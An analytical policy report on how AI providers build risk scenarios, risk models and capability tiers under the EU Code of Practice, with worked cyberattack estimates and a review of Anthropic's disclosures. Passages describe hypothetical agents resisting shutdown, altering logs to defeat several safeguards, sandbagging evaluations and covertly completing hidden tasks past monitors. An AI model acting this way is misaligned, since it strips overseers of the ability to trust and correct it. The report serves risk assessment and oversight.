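Scenario templates built around an actor are common in the industry. Future of Life Institute (2025) says Anthropic maps "actors, attack pathways, and harms". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that identifies the capabilities that would let a "threat actor" carry out each scenario. Murray and colleagues choose their scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a vector (the route of attack).

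Scenario writers can keep such a template for loss of control by treating the model as the attacker. The Code's glossary gives this some support, because its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models. This makes sense for security planning, since a barrier that keeps a model from copying itself out of the company has to work whatever the reason for the attempt.

If a provider writes "motive: self-preservation" in a scenario, it assumes a tendency that its evaluations should be testing for. An agent running in data centres might resist a stop command because it has a lasting aim of its own, or because it has followed a badly worded instruction too literally. These causes would need different remedies. A scenario is more useful if it describes the conditions under which the behaviour appears, how often it appears, and whether it continues when the model has no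 indication that it is being observed.

Experts also disagree widely about how likely such behaviour is to lead to loss of control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The article summarises the report's view that loss of control may occur if systems can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. A scenario that lists these abilities separately can be useful to people on both sides, because they can test for each one.

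A scenario without an attacker also requires different counts. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, and its basic equation does not need an attacker. It multiplies how often a triggering event happens, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the harm. But the first of the four factors in their detailed version is the number of threat actors, and they have tested the method mostly on cyber offence. For the data centres, a provider would instead have to estimate how many agents are running and how often their instructions conflict.

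A scenario should also identify any safeguard that the model can influence, because those safeguards may fail together. In the hospital attack, the model's refusals and the hospitals' offline backups are largely independent, so getting past one doesn't defeat the other. The agent in the data centres may be able to weaken several safeguards at once, because it writes the reports that engineers read and might also be able to alter the logs. If the provider gave each of three safeguards a 10% chance of failure and multiplied the figures as though they were independent, it would estimate that all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. The real figure could be far higher if one ability defeats all three.

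Analysts can also start with the model instead of an attacker. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which analysts begin with a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, then work out what could go wrong. This suits loss of control better, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an "overwhelming choice of scenarios".

The Code's rules on serious incidents offer a simpler starting point. A report under Measure 9.2 must cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the people affected, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It has no field for an attacker, so the same form works for crimes and accidents. A provider could use these fields for all its scenarios and add a description of the actor where there is one.

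A risk's name doesn't reliably indicate which template to use. Two of METR's eleven loss-of-control examples involve human attackers, including a state that steals a model and uses it to develop more dangerous ones. Conversely, when AI companies' own agents hack other firms, the harm is a cyberattack, but a scenario about a criminal gang would be poor preparation for it.

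## How do scenarios shape evaluations, risk estimates and release decisions?

Scenarios most directly affect a provider's tests, because evaluators must match the abilities of the attackers the scenarios describe. The provider also builds its risk model on the scenarios and considers them when estimating risk. Their effect on the release decision is less certain, because providers base that decision largely on risk tiers defined by what a model can do, and a new scenario may not change the tiers.

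For example, in the invented hospital attack from the worked scenarios above, six criminals use a public model to lock the patient records of 40 hospitals through a shared supplier.

### Testing what the attacker could get out of the model

Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full capabilities during an evaluation, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must also match what the misuse actors in the scenario could get out of the model, and test it with the kind of software and tools that the provider expects people to use.

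The criminals in the hospital scenario have agent software that can run code and keep working for days. To meet the requirement, the test needs similar software and at least as much computing time as the criminals could afford. Typing questions into a chat window would not be enough.

The computing budget can change an evaluation's result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated company network in which performance rose by up to 59% when the budget went from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt on a small budget might therefore succeed for criminals willing to spend more.

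A provider can't lower the standard for evaluations by describing incompetent attackers in its scenarios, because the state-of-the-art requirement applies to every scenario. Matching the attacker's capabilities in an evaluation matters most when the attacker has something ordinary testers lack, such as private data on hospital software that could be used to retrain the model.

The scenario about an agent in data centres has no misuse actor for evaluators to match, so the model's expected use matters more. Evaluators should give the model the maintenance tools and permissions that a cloud company would give it. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by recognising the test and deliberately performing badly.

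A test built on one scenario supports only a narrow conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the Beam model would help a novice more than another model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The scenario determined who took part, which virus they worked on and what they had to produce. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial had few participants and a significant outlier, and it involved no laboratory work. They treated the result as one input to their assessment and warned that it might not apply to other biological threats.

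According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), one reason for this caution is that the help a model provides depends on who receives it. Lone actors mainly gain information, while organised groups can combine it with skills and equipment they already have. The paper recommends that evaluators report results separately for each type of actor. A provider with one scenario about a novice and another about an expert team would need at least two sets of results.

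If a provider's case for release depends on the model's refusals, Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test the refusals as well, including under attack. For the hospital scenario, evaluators would try to get past the refusals as the criminals would. They would also have to consider whether the refusals are likely to keep working.

### From a scenario to an estimate

Under Measure 3.4, providers can estimate probability and severity in words instead of numbers, using a score such as "moderate" or a position on a matrix such as "unlikely" probability and "high" severity.

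Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear power plants, gave a widely used definition of risk in 1981. They began with three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the complete set of answers, written as triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is its consequences. In the Code, the scenario comes from Measure 2.2, and the probability and consequences come from Measure 3.4. A probability means little without its scenario, because a "3% chance of a cyberattack" could refer to an attack on one clinic or on every hospital in a country.

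Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 connects the scenario to the risk estimate. A common method is to divide the attack into steps and estimate the chance of each one, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Without the AI model's help, the criminals might have a 10% chance of breaking into the supplier, a 25% chance of getting from there into the hospitals, and a 40% chance of locking the records before anyone stops them. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of success. With the AI model's help, the chances might rise to 20%, 30% and 50%, which triples the overall chance to 3% even though no single step more than doubles.

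Suppose that all such groups together make 20 attempts a year, and that each successful attack costs €200 million.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | €40 million |
| The model makes attacks more effective | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | €120 million |
| The model also doubles the number of attempts | 40 | 3% | 1.2 | €240 million |

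The model adds €80 million a year if it only makes attacks more effective, and €200 million if it also attracts more attackers. A test of the model's hacking skills would help estimate the first effect but not the second, for which the provider needs evidence about how many groups would attack hospitals if they had the skills.

The same calculation can show how much a safeguard reduces the risk. If refusals leave half of the 20 attempts without the model's help, the average chance of success falls from 3% to 2%, and the expected loss falls from €120 million to €80 million. The provider could use figures like these for the comparison that Measure 7.3 requires.

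An expected loss is an average, so it can hide what a typical year looks like. Without the model, about four years in five would have no successful attack, and a bad year would cost €200 million or more. Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to probability times consequence because a rare disaster and a frequent small loss can have the same product. A total in euros also leaves out patient deaths, so the provider should estimate those separately.

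A scenario that nobody has written adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. For example, if a foreign state attempted a similar attack once every two years, with a 10% chance of success and €10 billion of damage per successful attack, the expected loss would be €500 million a year, more than twice the largest figure in the table. A provider that overlooked this attacker would leave out that loss, but its estimate would look just as precise.

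Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category for all scenarios not on the list, but analysts still have to guess its probability. Measure 3.2 of the Code offers some protection against missing scenarios by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Evaluators may then find something that belongs in a new scenario.

### A published attempt to put numbers on scenarios

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, led one of the more detailed attempts to quantify AI risk from scenarios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They favoured scenarios with historical precedents and removed any that were unrealistic, too similar to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI.

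In one scenario, gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For a world without useful AI, the researchers assumed ten gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The total damage comes to $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would earn about $210,000 before costs, which they found plausible.

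To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked the factors in this sum to two benchmarks (standard tests) of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity experts judged, for example, how much more often the gangs would break in if an AI model could solve a particular test problem. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert made 50 estimates for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges to find the likely spread of total losses.

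The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. For the ransomware gangs, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about $103 million a year, but their 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, some more than ten times as large.

In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers suspect this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates, so the apparent reduction may reflect the method more than the real world.

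Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assumed attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, and they did not model improvements in defence, so the results cannot show whether a provider's safeguards are good enough. The breakdown may be more useful than the totals because it shows which assumptions matter and where experts disagree. A provider that simply called the ransomware risk "moderate" would satisfy the Code's rules on format but would give another analyst little to check.

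### Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires providers to define risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. In the hospital example, a provider might set a tier at "completes a full attack on a simulated hospital network in at least one of ten attempts". For other systemic risks, providers may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

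The provider must also include a safety margin, but the Code does not set its size. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests miss some of its abilities, and that the safeguards fail. The provider in the example might treat the tier as reached once the model completes 80% of the steps in the attack.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) shows how much a safety result can depend on the way evaluators calculate it. The researchers tested 18 models on questions from 19 public benchmarks, rewording each request in several ways and placing it in a more realistic setting. Safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100 when they counted each model's worst response to a request instead of its average. Criminals can keep rewording a request until one version works, so the worst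 response is often the better guide to misuse, and a safety margin based on average scores could be too small.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will be, Measure 4.2 may require it to restrict or withdraw the model as well as add safeguards. The provider then carries out a new assessment, which includes the scenarios. For example, if it decides to offer the model's hacking capabilities only to vetted customers, it should rewrite the hospital scenario to explain how criminals might get past the vetting.

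### Can a scenario change the threshold?

The weakness in this process is that the estimated harm can change greatly while the capability tier stays the same. In the hospital example, the expected loss doubles from €120 million to €240 million when more groups join in, but the model's capabilities don't change. If the tier depends only on capabilities, the provider reaches the same conclusion in both cases. The Code allows providers to include risk estimates in their tiers but does not require it.

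Vanschoren (2025) writes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A less capable model can still be dangerous because of its tendencies or the scale on which people use it. Murray and colleagues add that companies that measure only capabilities cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk.

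Anterola and colleagues give an idea of how much a capability tier can leave out. They estimated the extra cybercrime that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could cause under different conditions of release:

- about $136 billion a year if anyone could download it;
- about $68 billion if anyone could use it through a public interface;
- about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could use it.

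The model's abilities are the same in all three cases. The amounts are very uncertain because they rest on the researchers' assumptions. For attacks that take over a large company's network, for instance, they assumed a 60% chance of success because the model had completed six of ten simulated attacks. When they instead multiplied the chances of success at each step, they got about 8%.

Defenders of capability tiers can reply that scenarios justify where the threshold lies. Measure 4.1 of the Code gives this reply some support, because it requires a provider to justify how its tiers keep the risks acceptable and to take the results of risk identification and analysis into account in its decision. A provider would struggle to explain why one successful attack in ten is the right threshold without describing who might attack and what damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues give risk models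 the same role, using them to inform where capability thresholds should lie but not to determine release decisions.

Their own proposal also shows the limits of this reply. They recommend stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can complete a full simulated attack on a company network at all. They chose this threshold because no model before 2026 had done so, and they say it would stay the same even if their estimates of harm changed. The scenarios help explain why the threshold matters, but they don't determine where it is set.

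The AI Office could check for this problem by asking a provider what change to its scenarios would have led to a lower tier. If no plausible change would, the scenarios probably had little influence on the decision. It could look for the answer in the Model Report, where Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.

### When the justification no longer holds

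Measure 7.2 also requires the provider to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Scenarios are a good source for these, because each one contains assumptions that could turn out to be wrong. For the hospital attack, the provider might list the following:

- a reliable way past the model's refusals spreads online;
- new agent software lets the model work for weeks instead of days;
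- police find evidence of 60 similar groups instead of 30;
- many more hospitals start using the same supplier.

With conditions this specific, the provider also knows what to monitor after release. A condition such as "the risk increases" would be of little use because nobody could tell when it had been met.

If one of the conditions occurs, the provider has reason to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6. Other reasons include a material change in the model's abilities, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and new research that undermines the original tests. For example, if attackers used a competitor's model in a ransomware attack on a bank, that could be a reason to review the hospital scenario.

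The deadline depends on what caused the update. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. Otherwise, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The test in Appendix 2.2 compares a new model with an earlier "safe reference model". The new model passes with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

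1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for that risk.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no other difference between the models, and has no other reason, that points to a material increase in risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about how the model works and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

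A model that passes this test frees the provider from several duties:

- arranging independent external evaluations for that risk (Appendix 3.5);
- giving external evaluators free access for that risk after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5);
- updating the Model Report every six months, if the model passes for every identified risk (Measure 7.6);
- publishing a summary of the Model Report and, if all its models pass, of its safety framework (Measure 10.2).

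The provider still has to carry out its own assessment, and it must justify the comparison in the Model Report.

These savings give providers an incentive to write scenarios so broad that almost nothing new counts as a different scenario. For example, the scenario "Criminals use the model to attack an essential service" would cover an attack by an agent that works alone for a week, even if the reference model could only answer questions.

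The first condition limits this tactic because it depends on what the provider can reasonably foresee, not just on what it wrote down. The AI Office could point to a new scenario that should have been obvious. The benchmark condition also excludes most new flagship models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. The test is more likely to matter for smaller, cheaper models and for versions that a provider adapts to a new use. Adapted versions are harder to judge because a model can gain powerful new tools without scoring higher on a benchmark. The third condition should catch such a change if the provider could foresee that it would materially increase the risk.

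Broad scenarios also have a cost for the provider, because they make it harder to show that its evaluators matched the attacker's abilities.

A workable rule would be to treat a scenario as materially different if it requires a test, safeguard or risk estimate that the reference model's assessment did not include. By this rule, the scenario in which an agent works alone for a week is clearly different, but one with the same attack on a different target may not be.

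A missing scenario can affect more than one model, because a provider may compare several later models with the same reference model. If an incident shows that the reference model was not safe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped. The Code does not automatically require the provider to withdraw the later models in the meantime, though Measure 4.2 still applies if their risks are no longer acceptable.

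## What have AI providers disclosed about their scenarios?

The public can see parts of some scenarios but cannot tell how many a provider has written. Anthropic's recent documents describe in some detail who might build a biological weapon with a model's help. For cyber offence, they describe only levels of ability, with no particular attacker or victim. Independent researchers, working mostly from 2025 documents, found that company frameworks focus on what models can do and connect this only loosely to particular harms. This evidence is not enough to determine whether a company complies with Measure 2.2, because the Code lets providers keep much of the relevant material private.

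### Who has signed, and what they publish

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including every company in the table below except xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of the 21 are far smaller than Google or OpenAI and may have no models with systemic risk to write scenarios for.

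Besides their safety frameworks, providers can disclose scenarios in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk across all its models. These are separate from the Model Reports that providers send to the AI Office, although the contents probably overlap.

Anthropic has two frameworks. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is the company's own policy. The Frontier Compliance Framework explains how the company meets legal requirements, including the Code and a California law on advanced AI.

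The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. "Not checked" means that the other companies may or may not have published this information.

| Provider and risk | Named scenarios | Actor | Steps to harm | Size of harm | Evaluation tied to the scenario |
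|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CBRN | Two "threat models", both limited to chemical and biological weapons | Yes: people with basic technical training; a well-resourced team without a top specialist | In outline | "Catastrophic", without a figure | Yes, for both |
| Anthropic: cyber offence | None; two tiers of ability | No | No | No | Tests relate to the tiers |
| Anthropic: loss of control | One threat model, divided into pathways | No attacker; a misaligned model with access to sensitive assets | Yes, as pathways | Higher odds of a global catastrophe, without a figure | Yes, including tests of covert behaviour |
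| Anthropic: harmful manipulation | Two | Only "a malicious actor" | Partly: the tasks in an online campaign | Size of the campaign, but not its effect | Yes |
| Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI: all four risks | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The number of scenarios depends partly on what counts as one. Anthropic's "threat models" fall between a risk and a scenario, as the Code uses those terms, and each could cover many different attacks or accidents.

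Anthropic has since released newer models, but its basic approach seems stable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, uses the same chemical and biological thresholds and again includes tests of the model on influence campaigns. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still covers biological and cyber threats, alignment risk and influence campaigns, according to Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

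### A detailed example: replacing a rare specialist

Anthropic's second threat model for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is about a well-resourced team that wants to develop a new weapon. The team would normally have to recruit one of the few specialists in the world with the necessary skills. In the threat model, the team uses the AI model instead and carries out the whole project, from design to dissemination.

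This description is specific enough to suggest testing whether people without the rare expertise, helped by the model, can do as well as people who have it. Anthropic reports that it and a research partner examined this using a harmless version of the problem. Five biologists with PhDs, paired with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

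Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and protecting a crop differs from building a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model cannot replace a specialist, although this result taken alone might suggest that it can. It cited the model's few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. In a separate exercise, biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Readers may disagree with Anthropic's conclusion, but they can at least see from the threat model what the evidence has to show.

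The first threat model, CB-1, instead concerns individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who want to make a known weapon. The automated tests for this threat model gave mixed results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. But when tested on designing DNA that evades screening by gene synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold.

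The model therefore crossed one threshold but not the other. If Anthropic had used a single scenario about "someone" making a biological weapon, it would have had to combine these findings into one answer, which could have hidden either the danger from novices or how little the model helped experts.

Neither disclosed threat model specifies a motive or how many people "catastrophic" harm would affect. Neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons, although Anthropic has said that its Frontier Compliance Framework does.

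During the tests, experts also used the model to develop scenarios for catastrophic attacks that were more detailed than the public ones, then rated how feasible the scenarios were and how much the model had helped. Anthropic published the ratings and a general description of the model's strengths and weaknesses, but not the scenarios themselves.

### A thin example: cyber offence

Anthropic's card describes two tiers for cyber offence. In Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete large-scale operations. In Tier 2, a model can carry out operations by itself and develop new methods.

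These tiers do not specify who attacks, what they attack or what happens to the victims. Tier 2 would fit both a gang that robs a bank and a foreign state that shuts down a power grid, and the defences against the two are very different.

The tests are much more specific than the tiers. In one, ExploitBench, the model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Automatic checks record how far it gets through 16 stages, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice. Mythos 5.1 completed 11.8 stages on average in a single attempt without further encouragement. The test measures technical skill well, but without a scenario it is hard to know what that skill would allow a particular attacker to do.

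Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2. Readers cannot tell from this how much more harm to expect if a later model reaches Tier 2.

Measure 4.1 requires capability tiers, and the company may also have written scenarios for cyber offence that it has not published. But people outside the company have little information for checking whether the tiers are in the right place.

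### Manipulation and loss of control

Anthropic's two manipulation scenarios look more like scenarios in the everyday sense. In one, someone directs the model to run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, the model looks for divisions between groups in a country and spreads emotional messages to inflame those divisions.

The scenarios also serve as the evaluation. Anthropic places a version of the model with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms, where it can open accounts, post messages and measure the response. Some of its accounts are banned during the test to see whether it can adapt. Over eight attempts at the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 23.5 and 26.

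These scores are within the range for Tier 2, at which a model can run a deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish strong models from even stronger ones. And the people it tried to influence were simulated by Claude. Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their beliefs change lastingly, which a test on simulated people cannot show.

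Both scenarios are about influencing the general public. Neither covers the other part of the Code's definition, which is misleading people who make high-stakes decisions.

Loss of control gets the longest treatment. Anthropic's threat model describes an AI system that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and the ability to act independently and hide what it is doing. Such a system might take actions that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The August risk report sets out specific pathways by which this could happen and assesses each one. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* puts the number of pathways at eight and describes Anthropic's other threat models as less formalised.

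The risk report's argument rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", addresses a question close to the one that arises under Measure 2.2, which is whether a set of scenarios is good enough.

Anthropic can revisit the claims for each new model instead of starting again. Claim 1, for example, is that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden tasks without detection in 22% of cases when it answered without extended reasoning, and in 13.9% with it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so in 15% of cases in both settings, though against a weaker monitor. Anthropic decided that the claim was not significantly weaker than before. Some readers may find that judgment generous, but Anthropic has disclosed both the claim and the figures that count against it.

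### What independent assessments found

The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) on 11 July 2025, one day after the Code. The researchers went through safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from over a dozen companies. For each safety and security measure, they collected passages that showed a company already doing or promising something similar. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

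The researchers worked from the third draft of the Code, not the final text, and they say their report does not indicate legal compliance. A passage they counted as relevant may be a single sentence in a framework. The mapping is good evidence that much of the draft had precedents in the industry, but a result about most of the measures is weak evidence about scenarios in particular.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, came closer to an assessment against the final Code in November 2025. To compare risk identification, it placed Measure 2.2 and related measures next to passages from company frameworks. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) did the same for risk thresholds, with frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dated April to September 2025. At least one comparison is now out of date, because Anthropic has since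 updated its scaling policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4.

The most detailed criticism is in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and 27 colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and compares AI practice with established standards and with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It lists unsolved problems and suggests who should work on each one, but does not score companies.

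On risk identification, they found that many company frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and are less systematic about how people access the model, which tools it has and where they use it.

They also found that companies usually decide whether a risk is acceptable by checking if a model has reached a certain capability level. Some frameworks, including Meta's and OpenAI's, connect these levels to general scenarios of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, such scenarios mainly establish that a harm is possible, and often leave out the surrounding conditions that affect how likely it is, such as how many attackers exist and what they want. Safeguards are then harder to justify because nobody has specified the accident or attack they should prevent.

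The researchers call risk modelling in frontier AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. They point to several promising methods, including the cyber models by Murray and colleagues, but see no agreed way to combine test results, incident reports and usage data. They add that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, which a single score such as "moderate" cannot represent well.

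This criticism applies closely to Anthropic's cyber tiers. It applies less to Anthropic's threat model for loss of control, which includes reliance on the model and access to sensitive assets, the kind of conditions the researchers found missing elsewhere. Timing may be one reason, because the paper came out in February 2026 and cites company frameworks from 2025.

Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote one of these assessments, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, and three of her co-authors also worked on the Oxford mapping. The two papers are therefore not fully independent, though this doesn't make their findings wrong.

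*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It covers how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but not the quality of their scenarios.

### How much does the Code require providers to publish?

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires providers to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A provider can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not mention scenarios, so a provider could publish an acceptable summary without any.

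The AI Office gets much more than the public does. Under Measure 7.7, the provider must give it access to the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report first. Under Measure 1.4, the provider must also give the office its full framework within five business days of approving it internally.

If a company's public documents contain no scenarios, it may have written none, or it may have given them only to the AI Office. A company that publishes good scenarios may still have overlooked the most dangerous one.

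Even the AI Office may not see every scenario. National security laws can require a provider to remove parts of its Model Report, and this seems most likely to affect scenarios about weapons and cyberattacks. As discussed above, it is also debatable whether the report has to contain the scenarios at all, so the office may have to ask for them.

### Why do providers withhold details, and what do critics say?

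Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two reasons for removing text: it could help people misuse the model, or it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate under the Code. A scenario that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions, a problem that biosecurity researchers know well. Details about how fast a company's research is progressing could help its competitors. Anthropic says it removed many of its indicators of research speed from the public version of the August risk report because they are sensitive.

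Critics mostly accept that some secrecy is necessary, but object that outsiders have to trust the company's own account of what it left out. GovAI, a research organisation, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's risk reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Ziosi and colleagues add that a lack of detail in public reports makes it harder to compare models and to have confidence in the results.

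A provider can let an independent reviewer see its confidential material. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR published its review. Anthropic's current scaling policy has rules on how to select such reviewers and what access they get.

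An external review can still leave the public with little to check. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied partly on a source of information it could not disclose. External reviewers may also lack independence. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block publication of negative results.

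Secrecy is a much weaker reason to leave out the basic parts of a scenario. Anthropic's CB-2 threat model specifies the team, its resources and the expertise it lacks, and none of this would help anyone make a weapon. The company could do the same for cyber offence. For example, it could describe a criminal group that attacks a water company but has no knowledge of industrial systems. This would teach criminals nothing, but it would help readers judge whether exploiting flaws in a web browser is the right test.

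## Should the scenarios explore possible futures or fix cases to plan against?

A provider needs both kinds of scenario. Exploratory scenarios help it find risks it has overlooked, while planning scenarios give it fixed cases for testing successive models. The Code names neither kind, but some of its measures are hard to carry out without exploration, and others without fixed cases. A sensible approach is to explore widely, choose a small planning set from the results and revise that set at least once a year. Whether all providers should plan against the same cases is less clear, but the best compromise is probably a small common set to which each provider adds its own cases.

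### What each kind is for

Herman Kahn made scenarios a tool of policy analysis in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. He wrote imagined sequences of events about nuclear war so that officials would think through a subject they preferred to avoid. The oil company Shell adapted the method for business around 1970. In one of its scenarios, oil-producing countries forced up the price, so its managers had discussed that possibility before the 1973 oil crisis.

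Later users applied the word "scenario" to almost any description of the future. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sorted these descriptions by the question that the user wants to answer. Their typology has three categories, each with two types, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists:

- **Predictive (what will happen?):** forecasts, and "what-if" scenarios about the effects of a particular event.
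- **Explorative (what can happen?):** external scenarios, about developments the user can't control, and strategic scenarios, about the consequences of the user's own choices.
- **Normative (how can we reach a target?):** preserving scenarios, which work within existing structures, and transforming scenarios, which change them.

Börjeson and colleagues note that Kahn would have refused to call a forecast a scenario. They include forecasts anyway because many practitioners call them scenarios. The Code is closer to Kahn, since it treats scenarios and forecasts separately.

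This typology has no separate category for planning scenarios. They usually begin as answers to "what can happen?", but the planner then fixes the details and checks whether the safeguards would be adequate. The same text can therefore serve both purposes. The invented attack on 40 hospitals is exploratory while the provider's staff discuss whether it could happen, and becomes a planning scenario once they test every new model against it.

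| | Exploratory scenario | Planning scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find overlooked risks and question assumptions | Test models and safeguards against an agreed case | Estimate what will happen, or when |
| How to build it | Combine uncertain factors in different ways | Choose a demanding case and fix its details | Turn data, trends and judgement into a probability or date |
| Signs of success | It reveals something that changes the analysis | It is stable, gives comparable results and is hard enough to expose weaknesses | It proves accurate, judged over many forecasts |
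| Common failure | It looks too much like the present | It is too easy or out of date | It is overconfident |

A set of exploratory scenarios can fail even if each one is good. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways this can happen. One is conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual. The other is a lack of balance, where the set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones. For cyber offence, a provider's set would be unbalanced if it had three scenarios about today's ransomware gangs and one in which AI shuts down every power grid in Europe.

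Balance matters much less in a planning set. A provider can reasonably fill it with difficult cases, because passing an easy test gives little reassurance about a model.

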